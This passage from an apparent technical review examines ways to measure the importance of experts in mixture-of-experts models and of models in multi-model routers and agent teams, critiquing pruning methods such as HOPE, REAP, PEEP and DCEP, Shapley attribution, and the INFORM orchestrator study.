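2. Average the products for each pair and arrange them in a square table. The diagonal holds each expert's own average squared contribution, which ranks experts almost exactly as REAP does.
3. Use a standard solver to find the set of experts, of the required number, with the smallest total over all the entries for its members.

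With 256 experts, the table has 65,536 entries per layer. Even so, filling it in and solving the problem took only about 7% to 8% longer than computing REAP in the two models that Tseng and colleagues timed. HOPE's choices stabilized after about 10,000 prompts, compared with 8,000 for REAP.

Tseng and colleagues prove that minimising the squared contribution, averaged over all tokens, minimises an upper bound on the substitution error. The version they tested instead averages each product over only the tokens that the pair shares. This change protects pairs that rarely run together, but the proof no longer applies, and interactions get far more weight. In GLM-4.5-Air, pair entries are on average a third as large as diagonal entries, but a set of 64 deleted experts has 63 pair entries for each diagonal entry. By a rough calculation, interactions therefore make up about 95% of the total that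 the solver minimises, compared with about half in the version covered by the proof if routing were even.

### How much the interactions help

Tseng and colleagues compared HOPE with four scores that rate each expert separately, in 54 combinations of model, sample text, pruning level and benchmark. HOPE ranked first in 39% of them and REAP in 15%, while frequency came last in 43 of the 54. HOPE did best at the heaviest pruning level, where its average rank was 1.58 out of 5, compared with 2.42 for REAP.

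Part of this comparison uses eight general tests whose results are hard to interpret. Deleting half of GLM-4.5-Air's experts with REAP raised its score on one mathematics test from 34% to 67%. Deleting half of Qwen3.5-35B's experts with HOPE raised its score on a trivia test from 0.35% to 10%. Pruning is unlikely to have added knowledge of mathematics or trivia, so these scores probably reflect the format of the answers as well as ability.

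SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on problems from real software projects, seems more informative. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after deleting half the experts, with either programming exercises or records of an AI agent fixing software as the sample text.

| Model and sample text | Unpruned | Frequency | EAN | MAN | REAP | HOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, exercises | 41.8 | 34.1 | 40.6 | 37.5 | 36.2 | 42.3 |
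| Qwen3.5-35B, agent records | 41.8 | 30.2 | 36.2 | 40.6 | 40.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, exercises | 50.2 | 45.7 | 48.3 | 41.8 | 39.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, agent records | 50.2 | 45.6 | 51.8 | 44.9 | 46.8 | 50.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, exercises | 28.7 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 23.7 | 26.9 | 28.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, agent records | 28.7 | 1.7 | 26.1 | 26.7 | 28.7 | 28.9 |

HOPE beats REAP in all six rows, by an average of 2.8 points. The gain probably comes from the interactions, because the two methods choose nearly the same experts when the interactions are set to zero.

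In Qwen3.5-122B, however, EAN beats HOPE with both samples, and even frequency beats HOPE with the programming exercises. EAN and frequency are totals, whereas REAP, MAN and HOPE rely on averages per use. The proof covers a version of HOPE that keeps the totals, and testing that version would show whether averaging causes HOPE's weaker results in this model.

HOPE also does not account for whether a remaining expert could take over a deleted expert's work. Its interaction term is zero for two experts that never run on the same token, and so is the one that Lin and colleagues estimate. In the three-expert example, no two experts share a token, so HOPE would predict no extra harm from deleting both copies. It can still protect groups of experts that run on the same token.

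### Experts that produce similar outputs

In *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) compare all the experts in a layer, whether or not the router selects them together. They run every expert on the sample text and average each expert's outputs into one vector. If many experts were near-copies, a few directions would account for most of these vectors, rather than the many needed if the experts did entirely different things.

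One of their measures is the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values of the table of vectors divided by the largest squared value. If the average outputs of A, B and C were equally long and C's was at right angles to the other two, the stable rank would be 3/2 = 1.5. If all three were at right angles to each other, it would be 3. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, this and two other measures never exceeded about 65% of the number of experts in a layer.

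These figures are weaker evidence of redundancy than they look. The stable rank also falls when one vector is much longer than the rest. Three unrelated experts would have a stable rank of only 1.02 if one had an average output ten times as long as the others'. Another measure counts groups of experts with similar outputs, but it defines "similar" relative to the typical distance between experts in the layer. With the setting Wang, Tao and colleagues used, 64 experts that all differed equally from one another would count as about 30 groups, and 128 as about 38.

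The two pruning methods they built on this idea are a better test. Each picks one expert at a time to keep, taking into account those already picked.

- PEEP (Projection Energy Expert Pruning) picks the expert whose average output adds the most in directions that the chosen experts do not yet cover.
- DCEP (Distributional Coverage Expert Pruning) picks experts so that every expert in the layer, kept or deleted, has a close match among those kept. It compares how much the outputs vary as well as their averages.

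Both methods handle the duplicates correctly. Once A is in the set, B adds no new direction and already has a perfect match, so both methods choose C next.

### Why frequency works as a weight

PEEP and DCEP also need a measure of which experts are most important to cover. Wang, Tao and colleagues tried several weights based on routing and chose activation frequency as the default because it was simple and worked well. Their finding is some of the best evidence in favour of frequency. The table shows average scores (in percent) for Qwen3-30B-A3B with half of its experts deleted. The unpruned model scores 77.3 on the general tests and 79.9 on mathematics.

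| Method | Four general tests | Four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 48.2 | 10.9 |
| Frequency alone | 29.4 | 53.0 |
| REAP | 55.9 | 57.3 |
| PEEP, no weights | 44.1 | 48.1 |
| PEEP, weighted by frequency | 56.7 | 57.6 |
| PEEP, weighted by average router score per use | 47.9 | 62.8 |
| DCEP, no weights | 43.4 | 58.5 |
| DCEP, weighted by frequency | 56.6 | 60.9 |
| DCEP, weighted by average router score per use | 48.0 | 61.6 |

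On the general tests, pruning by frequency alone is much worse than random deletion, yet the same counts add about 13 points to both PEEP and DCEP when used as weights. This is probably because both methods compare outputs to determine whether an expert is replaceable, and use frequency only to indicate how much of the text depends on each kind of output. If only one of A, B and C could stay, frequency would favour keeping a copy over keeping C, which would add 40 nats of loss instead of 490. In PEEP, the weight also multiplies the squared size of the expert's average output, so the result is closer to a total contribution than to a selection count.

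The weights may also correct a flaw in the unweighted methods. These methods average an expert's output over many tokens that the router would never send to it, and they count an expert that almost never runs as much as one that runs constantly.

The benefit depends on the sample text, as it does when frequency is the only score. Wang, Tao and colleagues used mathematics problems as the sample for the mathematics tests and C4, which is mostly English, for the general tests. Weighting by frequency lowered the score on C-Eval, a general test in Chinese, in seven of eight combinations of model, method and pruning level. In Qwen3 with half its experts deleted, PEEP's C-Eval score fell from 50.7% to 44.4%, even though its average on the four general tests rose. None of the tests involved programming, where pruning by frequency on C4 had failed most badly.

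Frequency was not always the best weight. In Qwen3 with half its experts deleted, weighting by the average router score per use did better on mathematics than weighting by frequency, although two of the four tests have only 30 problems each. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, frequency weights changed the average over all tests by at most 0.7 points in either direction. The average router score over all tokens, a form of routing mass, worked about as well as frequency in both models.

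### Dividing the credit

Another approach is to divide credit for the model's performance among its experts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Important Experts for Mixture-of-Experts Models Pruning Through a Theoretical Perspective*, do this with Shapley values, from cooperative game theory. An expert's Shapley value is how much it improves the model when it joins the layer, averaged over all possible orders of adding the experts one at a time to an empty layer.

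Suppose that deleting all three experts in the earlier example raises the loss by 530 nats. Whichever copy is added first lowers the loss by 490 nats, and the other then has no effect. Each copy comes before the other in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 245 nats. C always lowers the loss by 40 nats, so its value is 40. The three values add up to 530 nats, the layer's whole contribution.

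Shapley values describe the copies more fairly than single ablations, which score them at zero, and like routing frequency, they rank the copies above C. But they are a poor guide to which expert to delete first, because removing C increases the loss by 40 nats and removing one copy doesn't increase it at all. Shapley values give identical experts equal credit, so they cannot show that one copy should be deleted and the other kept.

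Calculating the values exactly is impossible for large layers, because 64 experts can join in about 10⁸⁹ different orders. Huang and colleagues instead estimate them from random samples. They stop before so few experts remain that the model's behaviour becomes unstable, and they use the router's probabilities to focus on sets that are likely to matter. Each expert's credit still depends on how the model performs with those sets. After they deleted a quarter of the experts in Qwen2-57B-A14B, its perplexity rose by 0.92 and it kept over 96.4% of its average accuracy.

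An expert's credit is only as informative as the performance measure used to calculate it. *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) uses a similar formula to separate essential experts from merely popular ones, but defines a group's value as the number of times the router selected exactly that combination. Because the calculation includes no outputs, losses or task scores, it can identify experts that the router tends to select together but cannot determine whether the model would perform worse without them.

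## Routers that choose among whole language models

Some systems route questions among whole language models instead of among experts inside a layer. Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied such a system in *Disentangling Causal Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, using a set of analyses they call INFORM. They concluded that "routing dominance is a poor proxy for functional necessity", the most direct statement of the idea in the literature. Their evidence is weaker than this wording suggests, because their main comparison is between two properties of the router, neither of which measures how much the answers depend on a model.

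### How the orchestrator builds a chain of models

Ghosh and colleagues trained an orchestrator, a router that can call several models in turn. It has ten models to choose from, each with about 8 billion parameters: four copies of LLaMA 3.1, three of Qwen3 and three of a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The models' weights stay fixed. Copies of the same model differ mainly in temperature, which controls how random their word choice is.

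1. All ten models start an answer. BERT, a small and older language model, turns the first 512 tokens of each draft into a vector, hᵢ for model i.
2. The orchestrator computes a table of handover probabilities, C. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the probability of passing from model i to model j, so each row adds up to 1.
3. It gives every model a selection score and converts the scores into probabilities, which determine the starting model and its successors.
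4. The chosen models run one after another. Each reads the earlier answers and can extend or correct them.

The selection score is

score of model i = aᵢ + φᵢ + ½ Σⱼ (Cᵢⱼ + Cⱼᵢ) − γ · t,

where aᵢ depends on the input, φᵢ is a learned bonus for that model, and γ · t is a penalty that grows with the position t in the chain. Because every row of C adds up to 1, the terms Cᵢⱼ contribute the same ½ to every model's score. Only the terms Cⱼᵢ, the probabilities that other models hand over to model i, can favour one model over another.

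Unlike an unselected expert in an MoE layer, a model that never joins the chain can still affect the output, because the orchestrator reads all ten drafts before it chooses.

### Two measures of importance

Ghosh and colleagues define a model's relational importance as its incoming routing mass,

uⱼ = Σ Cᵢⱼ, summed over all other models i.

A model's mass can differ from how often it is called. Suppose the orchestrator always starts with model A, which always hands over to B, and the chain then ends. Seven other models would hand over to C if they ran, but they never run. C then has a mass of 7 and B has a mass of about 1, although the orchestrator always calls B and never calls C.

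Intrinsic importance is the size of a gradient,

Iᵢ = ‖∇ log P(i)‖, taken with respect to hᵢ,

where P(i) is the probability that the orchestrator selects model i. It measures how much a small change in the model's draft would change its chance of selection. If the orchestrator chose a model every time regardless of what it wrote, the model's intrinsic importance would be zero, even if every correct answer came from it.

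The two measures are therefore closely related to the level and slope of the selection score. Incoming mass is part of that score, and the gradient measures how steeply the score responds to the draft. When the level is high and the slope is shallow, the orchestrator's choice is stable, but the system may still need the model.

The formula for intrinsic importance may even give lower values to frequently chosen models. If the scores pass through a softmax and a draft affects only its own model's score, the gradient equals (1 − P(i)) times the slope of the score. A model with a selection probability of 0.1 would then have nine times the intrinsic importance of one with a probability of 0.9, if their scores respond equally to their drafts. Elsewhere, Ghosh and colleagues describe the measure as the gradient of the score itself, which would avoid this problem.

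In a list of common questions, they acknowledge the main limitation, which is that intrinsic importance measures a model's influence on routing, not its accuracy or the quality of its output, and does not establish causation in the formal sense. The journal version, *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, replaces "causal" in the earlier title with "intrinsic", which describes the measure better.

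### How closely the two measures agree

Ghosh and colleagues tested the system on GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They describe the two measures as well aligned on GSM8K, partly aligned on HumanEval and least aligned on MMLU. They also computed the rank correlation between the measures across the ten models after each of five training epochs (passes through the training data). The table shows averages calculated from their results.

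| Task | Range over five epochs | Average | Final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| MMLU | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| HumanEval | 0.15 to 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

These figures support only part of the description. GSM8K has the highest average, but 0.44 is a moderate correlation, and HumanEval, not MMLU, has the lowest average.

All 15 correlations are positive, so models with more routing mass tended to have somewhat more influence on the orchestrator. Only one correlation is statistically significant, which Ghosh and colleagues take as evidence that routing is an unreliable guide to influence. With ten models, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and a true correlation of 0.44 would go undetected about three times in four. The results rule out a near-perfect match, but the true relationship could be anywhere from weak to fairly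 strong.

### Masking a whole model

Ghosh and colleagues also masked the model with the highest intrinsic importance, so the orchestrator could not use it. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much this changed the choice of starting model and the handover probabilities. For comparison, they masked the model with the most incoming routing mass.

| Task | Change in starting choice, most influential masked | Change in handovers, most influential masked | Change in handovers, most routed masked | Accuracy, most influential masked |
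|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.428 | 2.366 | 1.40 | 76.9% (−5.8 points) |
| GSM8K | 0.905 | 1.377 | 0.11 | 70.9% (−2.3 points) |
| HumanEval | 0.851 | 0.300 | 0.81 | 85.0% (−3.4 points) |

On MMLU, masking the most influential model changed the handovers between models 5.5 times as much as it changed the choice of starting model. On HumanEval, masking changed the starting choice more. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the importance of a sound first draft when writing code. In a separate test, forcing the same sequence of models on every question reduced performance most on HumanEval.

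Masking the most influential model disrupted the handovers more than masking the most routed model on GSM8K, but less on HumanEval. Both differences kept the same sign in all five epochs, which gives a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs. The paired t-test gave p-values of 0.0065 for GSM8K and 0.022 for HumanEval, but the five epochs are successive stages of one training run, not independent samples. On MMLU, the effect of masking the most routed model varied so much between epochs that neither test found a reliable difference.

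Surprisingly, masking the most routed model did not always change the handovers the most. If masking only spread a model's share p of the probability over the others, the new distribution would diverge from the old one by −ln(1 − p), which rises with p. The divergence would be 0.69 for a model with half of the probability and 0.11 for one with an even share of a tenth. The masking in these tests probably did more than redistribute probability, perhaps by changing how the orchestrator scored the remaining models.

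The most serious gap is that Ghosh and colleagues report the loss of accuracy for the most influential model but not for the most routed model or a random one. Without those figures, the experiment cannot show whether the answers depend less on frequently routed models than on influential ones.

The accuracy figures also have problems. The drop of 2.3 points on GSM8K implies an unmasked score of 73.2%, but Ghosh and colleagues report 94.0% at the end of training. For MMLU and HumanEval, the implied scores match the reported end-of-training results exactly. If 94.0% is the right baseline for GSM8K, masking one model lowered the score by 23.1 points. On HumanEval, the drop of 3.4 points amounts to at most five or six problems.

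The MMLU result suggests that part of the loss comes from the orchestrator itself. With one model masked, the system scored 76.9%, slightly less than DeepSeek-R1 alone (78.2%). In a pool of ten, masking one model leaves at least two other copies or close variants of it, so the pool would have lost little ability. The orchestrator had learned to work with all ten drafts and apparently performed poorly without one of them. However, the matching unmasked scores come from a table for a pool of only three models, in which masking would remove one kind of model altogether.

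Ghosh and colleagues add to the confusion by using the term "interaction hub" in two ways. They first apply it to models that receive a lot of routing but have little influence on the orchestrator. When they discuss masking, they apply it to the most influential models, because removing those disrupts the handovers. A reader who combines the two passages could conclude that hubs are both unimportant and essential. If a hub is a component that receives a large share of the routing, only the models in the first group are hubs by definition.

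### Identical models and forced concentration

Some of the differences in how likely the ten models are to start the chain cannot reflect ability. According to the list of settings, models 1, 7 and 10 are all LLaMA 3.1 with a temperature of 0.000008, which makes their output almost deterministic, so all three should write nearly the same draft for a given question. Yet on HumanEval, their probabilities of starting the chain were 6.4%, 0.3% and 12.8% after the first epoch, and 3.6%, 3.1% and 16.6% after the fourth. They were similar only after the fifth, at 6.5%, 5.5% and 4.4%.

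The table C treats identical drafts alike, so these gaps must come mostly from what the orchestrator learned about each model's place in the list, such as the bonus φ, or from noise. A high selection probability for model 10 is therefore not evidence that it differs from models 1 and 7.

Identical models also complicate masking, just as duplicate experts complicate ablation. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when every member of a team of language models had an identical clone, removing one member at a time made each seem to contribute nothing.

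Ghosh and colleagues describe the settings inconsistently. A second list, which gives each of the ten models' scores, has three copies of LLaMA and four of DeepSeek-R1, and no two models share both a type and a temperature. If that list is correct, the objection is weaker but still applies. The copies of LLaMA score between 33.0% and 35.1% on MMLU, while every copy of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 scores above 76%. Telling LLaMA from the other models would therefore matter far more to the orchestrator than telling the copies of LLaMA apart.

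Training also forces the routing to concentrate on a few models, because a schedule reduces the number of active models from ten to one as the orchestrator becomes more confident. Ghosh and colleagues report that centralisation often increases before the routing becomes confident. They describe this as the orchestrator learning which models to rely on before it learns how confidently to choose, and acknowledge that the schedule contributes to the pattern. Training without the schedule would show how much the routing concentrates on its own.

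Other parts of the training objective also affect routing mass. One rewards the orchestrator for favouring models whose output resembles that of a larger model, gpt-oss-20b. Another penalises differences between Cᵢⱼ and Cⱼᵢ. If this penalty made C fully symmetric, every column would add up to 1, as every row does, and incoming mass could differ between models only through the diagonal entries. Load balancing has a similar effect in an MoE model.

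Other learned coordinators can also come to rely on a few models. *TRINITY* (2025) reports that after training, its coordinator chose only three closed models on a programming benchmark. The researchers could then lift a limit on output length that they had imposed only because of the hardware available for the open models.

### A cascade of three models

Ghosh and colleagues tried a similar analysis on a cascade, a simpler system that queries models in a fixed order and stops as soon as one is confident enough. Theirs ran LLaMA-3.2-1B, then Qwen2.5-3B, then Mistral-7B on a mixture of the three benchmarks. They defined a model's intrinsic importance as the average size of

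∂(probability of stopping at the model) / ∂(its uncertainty).

The first model produced most of the final answers, but a later one had the highest intrinsic importance. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as another case in which frequency and importance diverge.

In a cascade, however, the stopping frequency depends heavily on the order of the models. Suppose three models run on 100%, 40% and 15% of questions and stop the process on 60%, 25% and 15%. Putting another model first would change these percentages even if the models themselves stayed the same. Skipping a model also changes the stopping frequencies, because the questions it would have answered must stop at another model. The experiment did not measure whether skipping a model made the answers worse.

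Its results also raise doubts about whether intrinsic importance predicts the effects of removing a model. Two models had similar intrinsic importance, but skipping one of them changed the stopping pattern only slightly. Ghosh and colleagues count this as evidence against relying on frequency, but it is at least as much evidence against relying on gradients.

Another test checked whether intrinsic importance depends on the model that encodes the drafts. Replacing BERT with another encoder gave nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.87, and changing how the encoder summarises a draft gave correlations of 0.84 to 0.95. This test used a pool of five copies of Qwen3-8B, so the stable ranking may mostly reflect a stable preference for certain positions in the list. The system's accuracy is also puzzling. It reached 96.1% on MMLU, while a single Qwen3-8B scores about 77% and the pool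 of three different models scored 82.7%. The experiments may have used different sets of questions.

### Removing an agent and replacing its model

In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how removing agents from a team affects its results. Each agent was a language model, GPT-5.4, with a role and a set of tools. The teams had four or five workers, with or without an orchestrator, and their tasks covered planning, office work, research and programming. The researchers removed agents in all possible combinations and used Shapley values to divide the change in success among the agents.

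They also replaced an agent's underlying model with gpt-oss-120b while keeping its role, instructions and tools. In every team with an orchestrator, removing it lowered task success by 16 to 34 percentage points, more than removing any worker did. Replacing the orchestrator's model generally changed success by between −4 and +3 points, so the orchestrator didn't need to run on GPT-5.4.

A log of calls would not distinguish these cases, because the orchestrator appears in it equally often whether its model is hard or easy to replace. In contrast, replacing the programming agent's model lowered success in every type of team. Removing the agent lowered success by 62 to 64 points in teams without an orchestrator, because only this agent could edit the solution.

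Components in these teams can also be called about equally often but differ greatly in importance. Each worker generally gets a turn in every round, so the workers' call counts probably differ little. But on the programming tasks, one of the four workers had almost all the importance. The teams without an orchestrator scored 0.11 and 0.15 on a measure that is 1 when agents share importance equally and 0 when one agent has all of it. In the office tasks, two workers had identical roles, and adding the second didn't improve results further.

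An agent can also use a lot of computation without helping. In the office tasks, Lu, Huang and colleagues used 100 tasks to pick the agent whose removal looked most beneficial, then removed it on 200 others. Success rose by 3.5 points and token use fell by 26.5%, which is more than one agent's even share in a team of five or six. Some of that saving may have come from the other agents having less to read. But removing an agent lowered success in 91% of the combinations of agent, task and team type.

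Asking a language model to predict the effect of a removal was not a reliable substitute for carrying it out. On a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success when the smaller team failed.

Ghosh and colleagues give a small example in their comparison with MetaGPT, which assigns language models fixed roles in a software team. MetaGPT called all five roles once per problem and solved 85.9% of HumanEval. With the same roles, their orchestrator called the engineer on 69% of problems, the architect on 32%, the tester on 26%, the product manager on 10% and the project manager on 7%. It solved 87.1%. MetaGPT therefore called the two managers every time because its workflow was fixed, although most problems did not require them.

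Neither research group compared how often each agent was called with the effect of removing it. Lu, Huang and colleagues did remove agents in order of token use in a medical system, but only as a baseline for other rankings. A direct test would record how often a router calls each model, remove the models one at a time and compare the call counts with the losses in accuracy. Repeating the test with the router retrained after each removal would show how much of each loss came from the missing model and how much from a router that had not adapted.

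### When the router picks one model per question

Many commercial routers do not build chains. They send each question to one model, and the usual aim is to save money by using expensive models only where they help. The earlier formula then takes a simple form. If removing a model sends its questions to a substitute and leaves the rest alone,

total importance = share of questions × (the model's accuracy − the substitute's accuracy),

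with both accuracies measured on the questions that the model used to receive.

Suppose a router sends 70% of questions to a strong model, which answers 90% of those questions correctly, while a cheaper substitute would answer 89% of the same questions correctly. Removing the strong model lowers overall accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. If the router sends 5% of questions to a specialist that answers 80% of them correctly, and its substitute would manage only 40%, removing the specialist lowers overall accuracy by 2 points.

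Several findings suggest that routers often send questions to a model that is barely better than the alternatives. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) reports that routers call the strongest model more often as the budget rises, even for questions that cheaper models answer equally well. An ideal router, which knows in advance how well each model would answer, still uses cheaper models for a substantial fraction of questions.

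The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a likely reason that routers favour the strongest model. Researchers train these routers to predict each model's score, but the router's choice depends only on which prediction is highest. If two models would score 0.90 and 0.91, an error of 0.02 can reverse the choice. As more models become affordable, such errors increasingly favour the strongest one. The router therefore chooses the strongest model more often in cases where that model's advantage over the others is smallest.

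How often a router picks a model can also reflect the topic of the questions more than their need for that model. According to *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026), routers often send most questions from one data source to the same model, regardless of difficulty. In one comparison, a strong model, Opus 5, had its largest advantage over a small model on moderately hard questions. The advantage shrank on the hardest questions, where both usually failed. Two or three well-chosen models came close to the best accuracy that routing by difficulty could achieve. With such a small set, sending hard questions to the stronger model was no more accurate than routing at random for the same cost.

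*LLMRouterBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for larger pools. Even with an ideal router, expanding a very small pool to a moderate size provides most of the benefit, and further models add little. A small pool of the most accurate models also outperforms a random pool of the same size. Most models in a large pool therefore have close substitutes, so removing one would reduce performance only slightly, however often the router selects it.

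The strongest model can be an exception. *LatentRouter* (2026) tests a router for models that handle both images and text by removing models from the pool. Removing the strongest model lowered performance the most, removing the cheapest had little effect, and removing a random one fell in between. If a router also calls the strongest model most often, that model's frequency and total importance will match, even though a cheaper model could have answered many of the questions it received.
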